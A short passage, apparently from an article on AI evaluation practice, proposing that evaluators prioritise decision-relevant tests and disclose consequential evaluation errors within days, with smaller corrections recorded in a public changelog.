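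Evaluators also have limited time. The French institute advises starting with whether a test matters to a decision, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. The same principle could determine how errors are disclosed. An error that might change which safeguards a company uses, or what a government believes a model can do, would require notice within days. Smaller errors could go into a public changelog with the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change.
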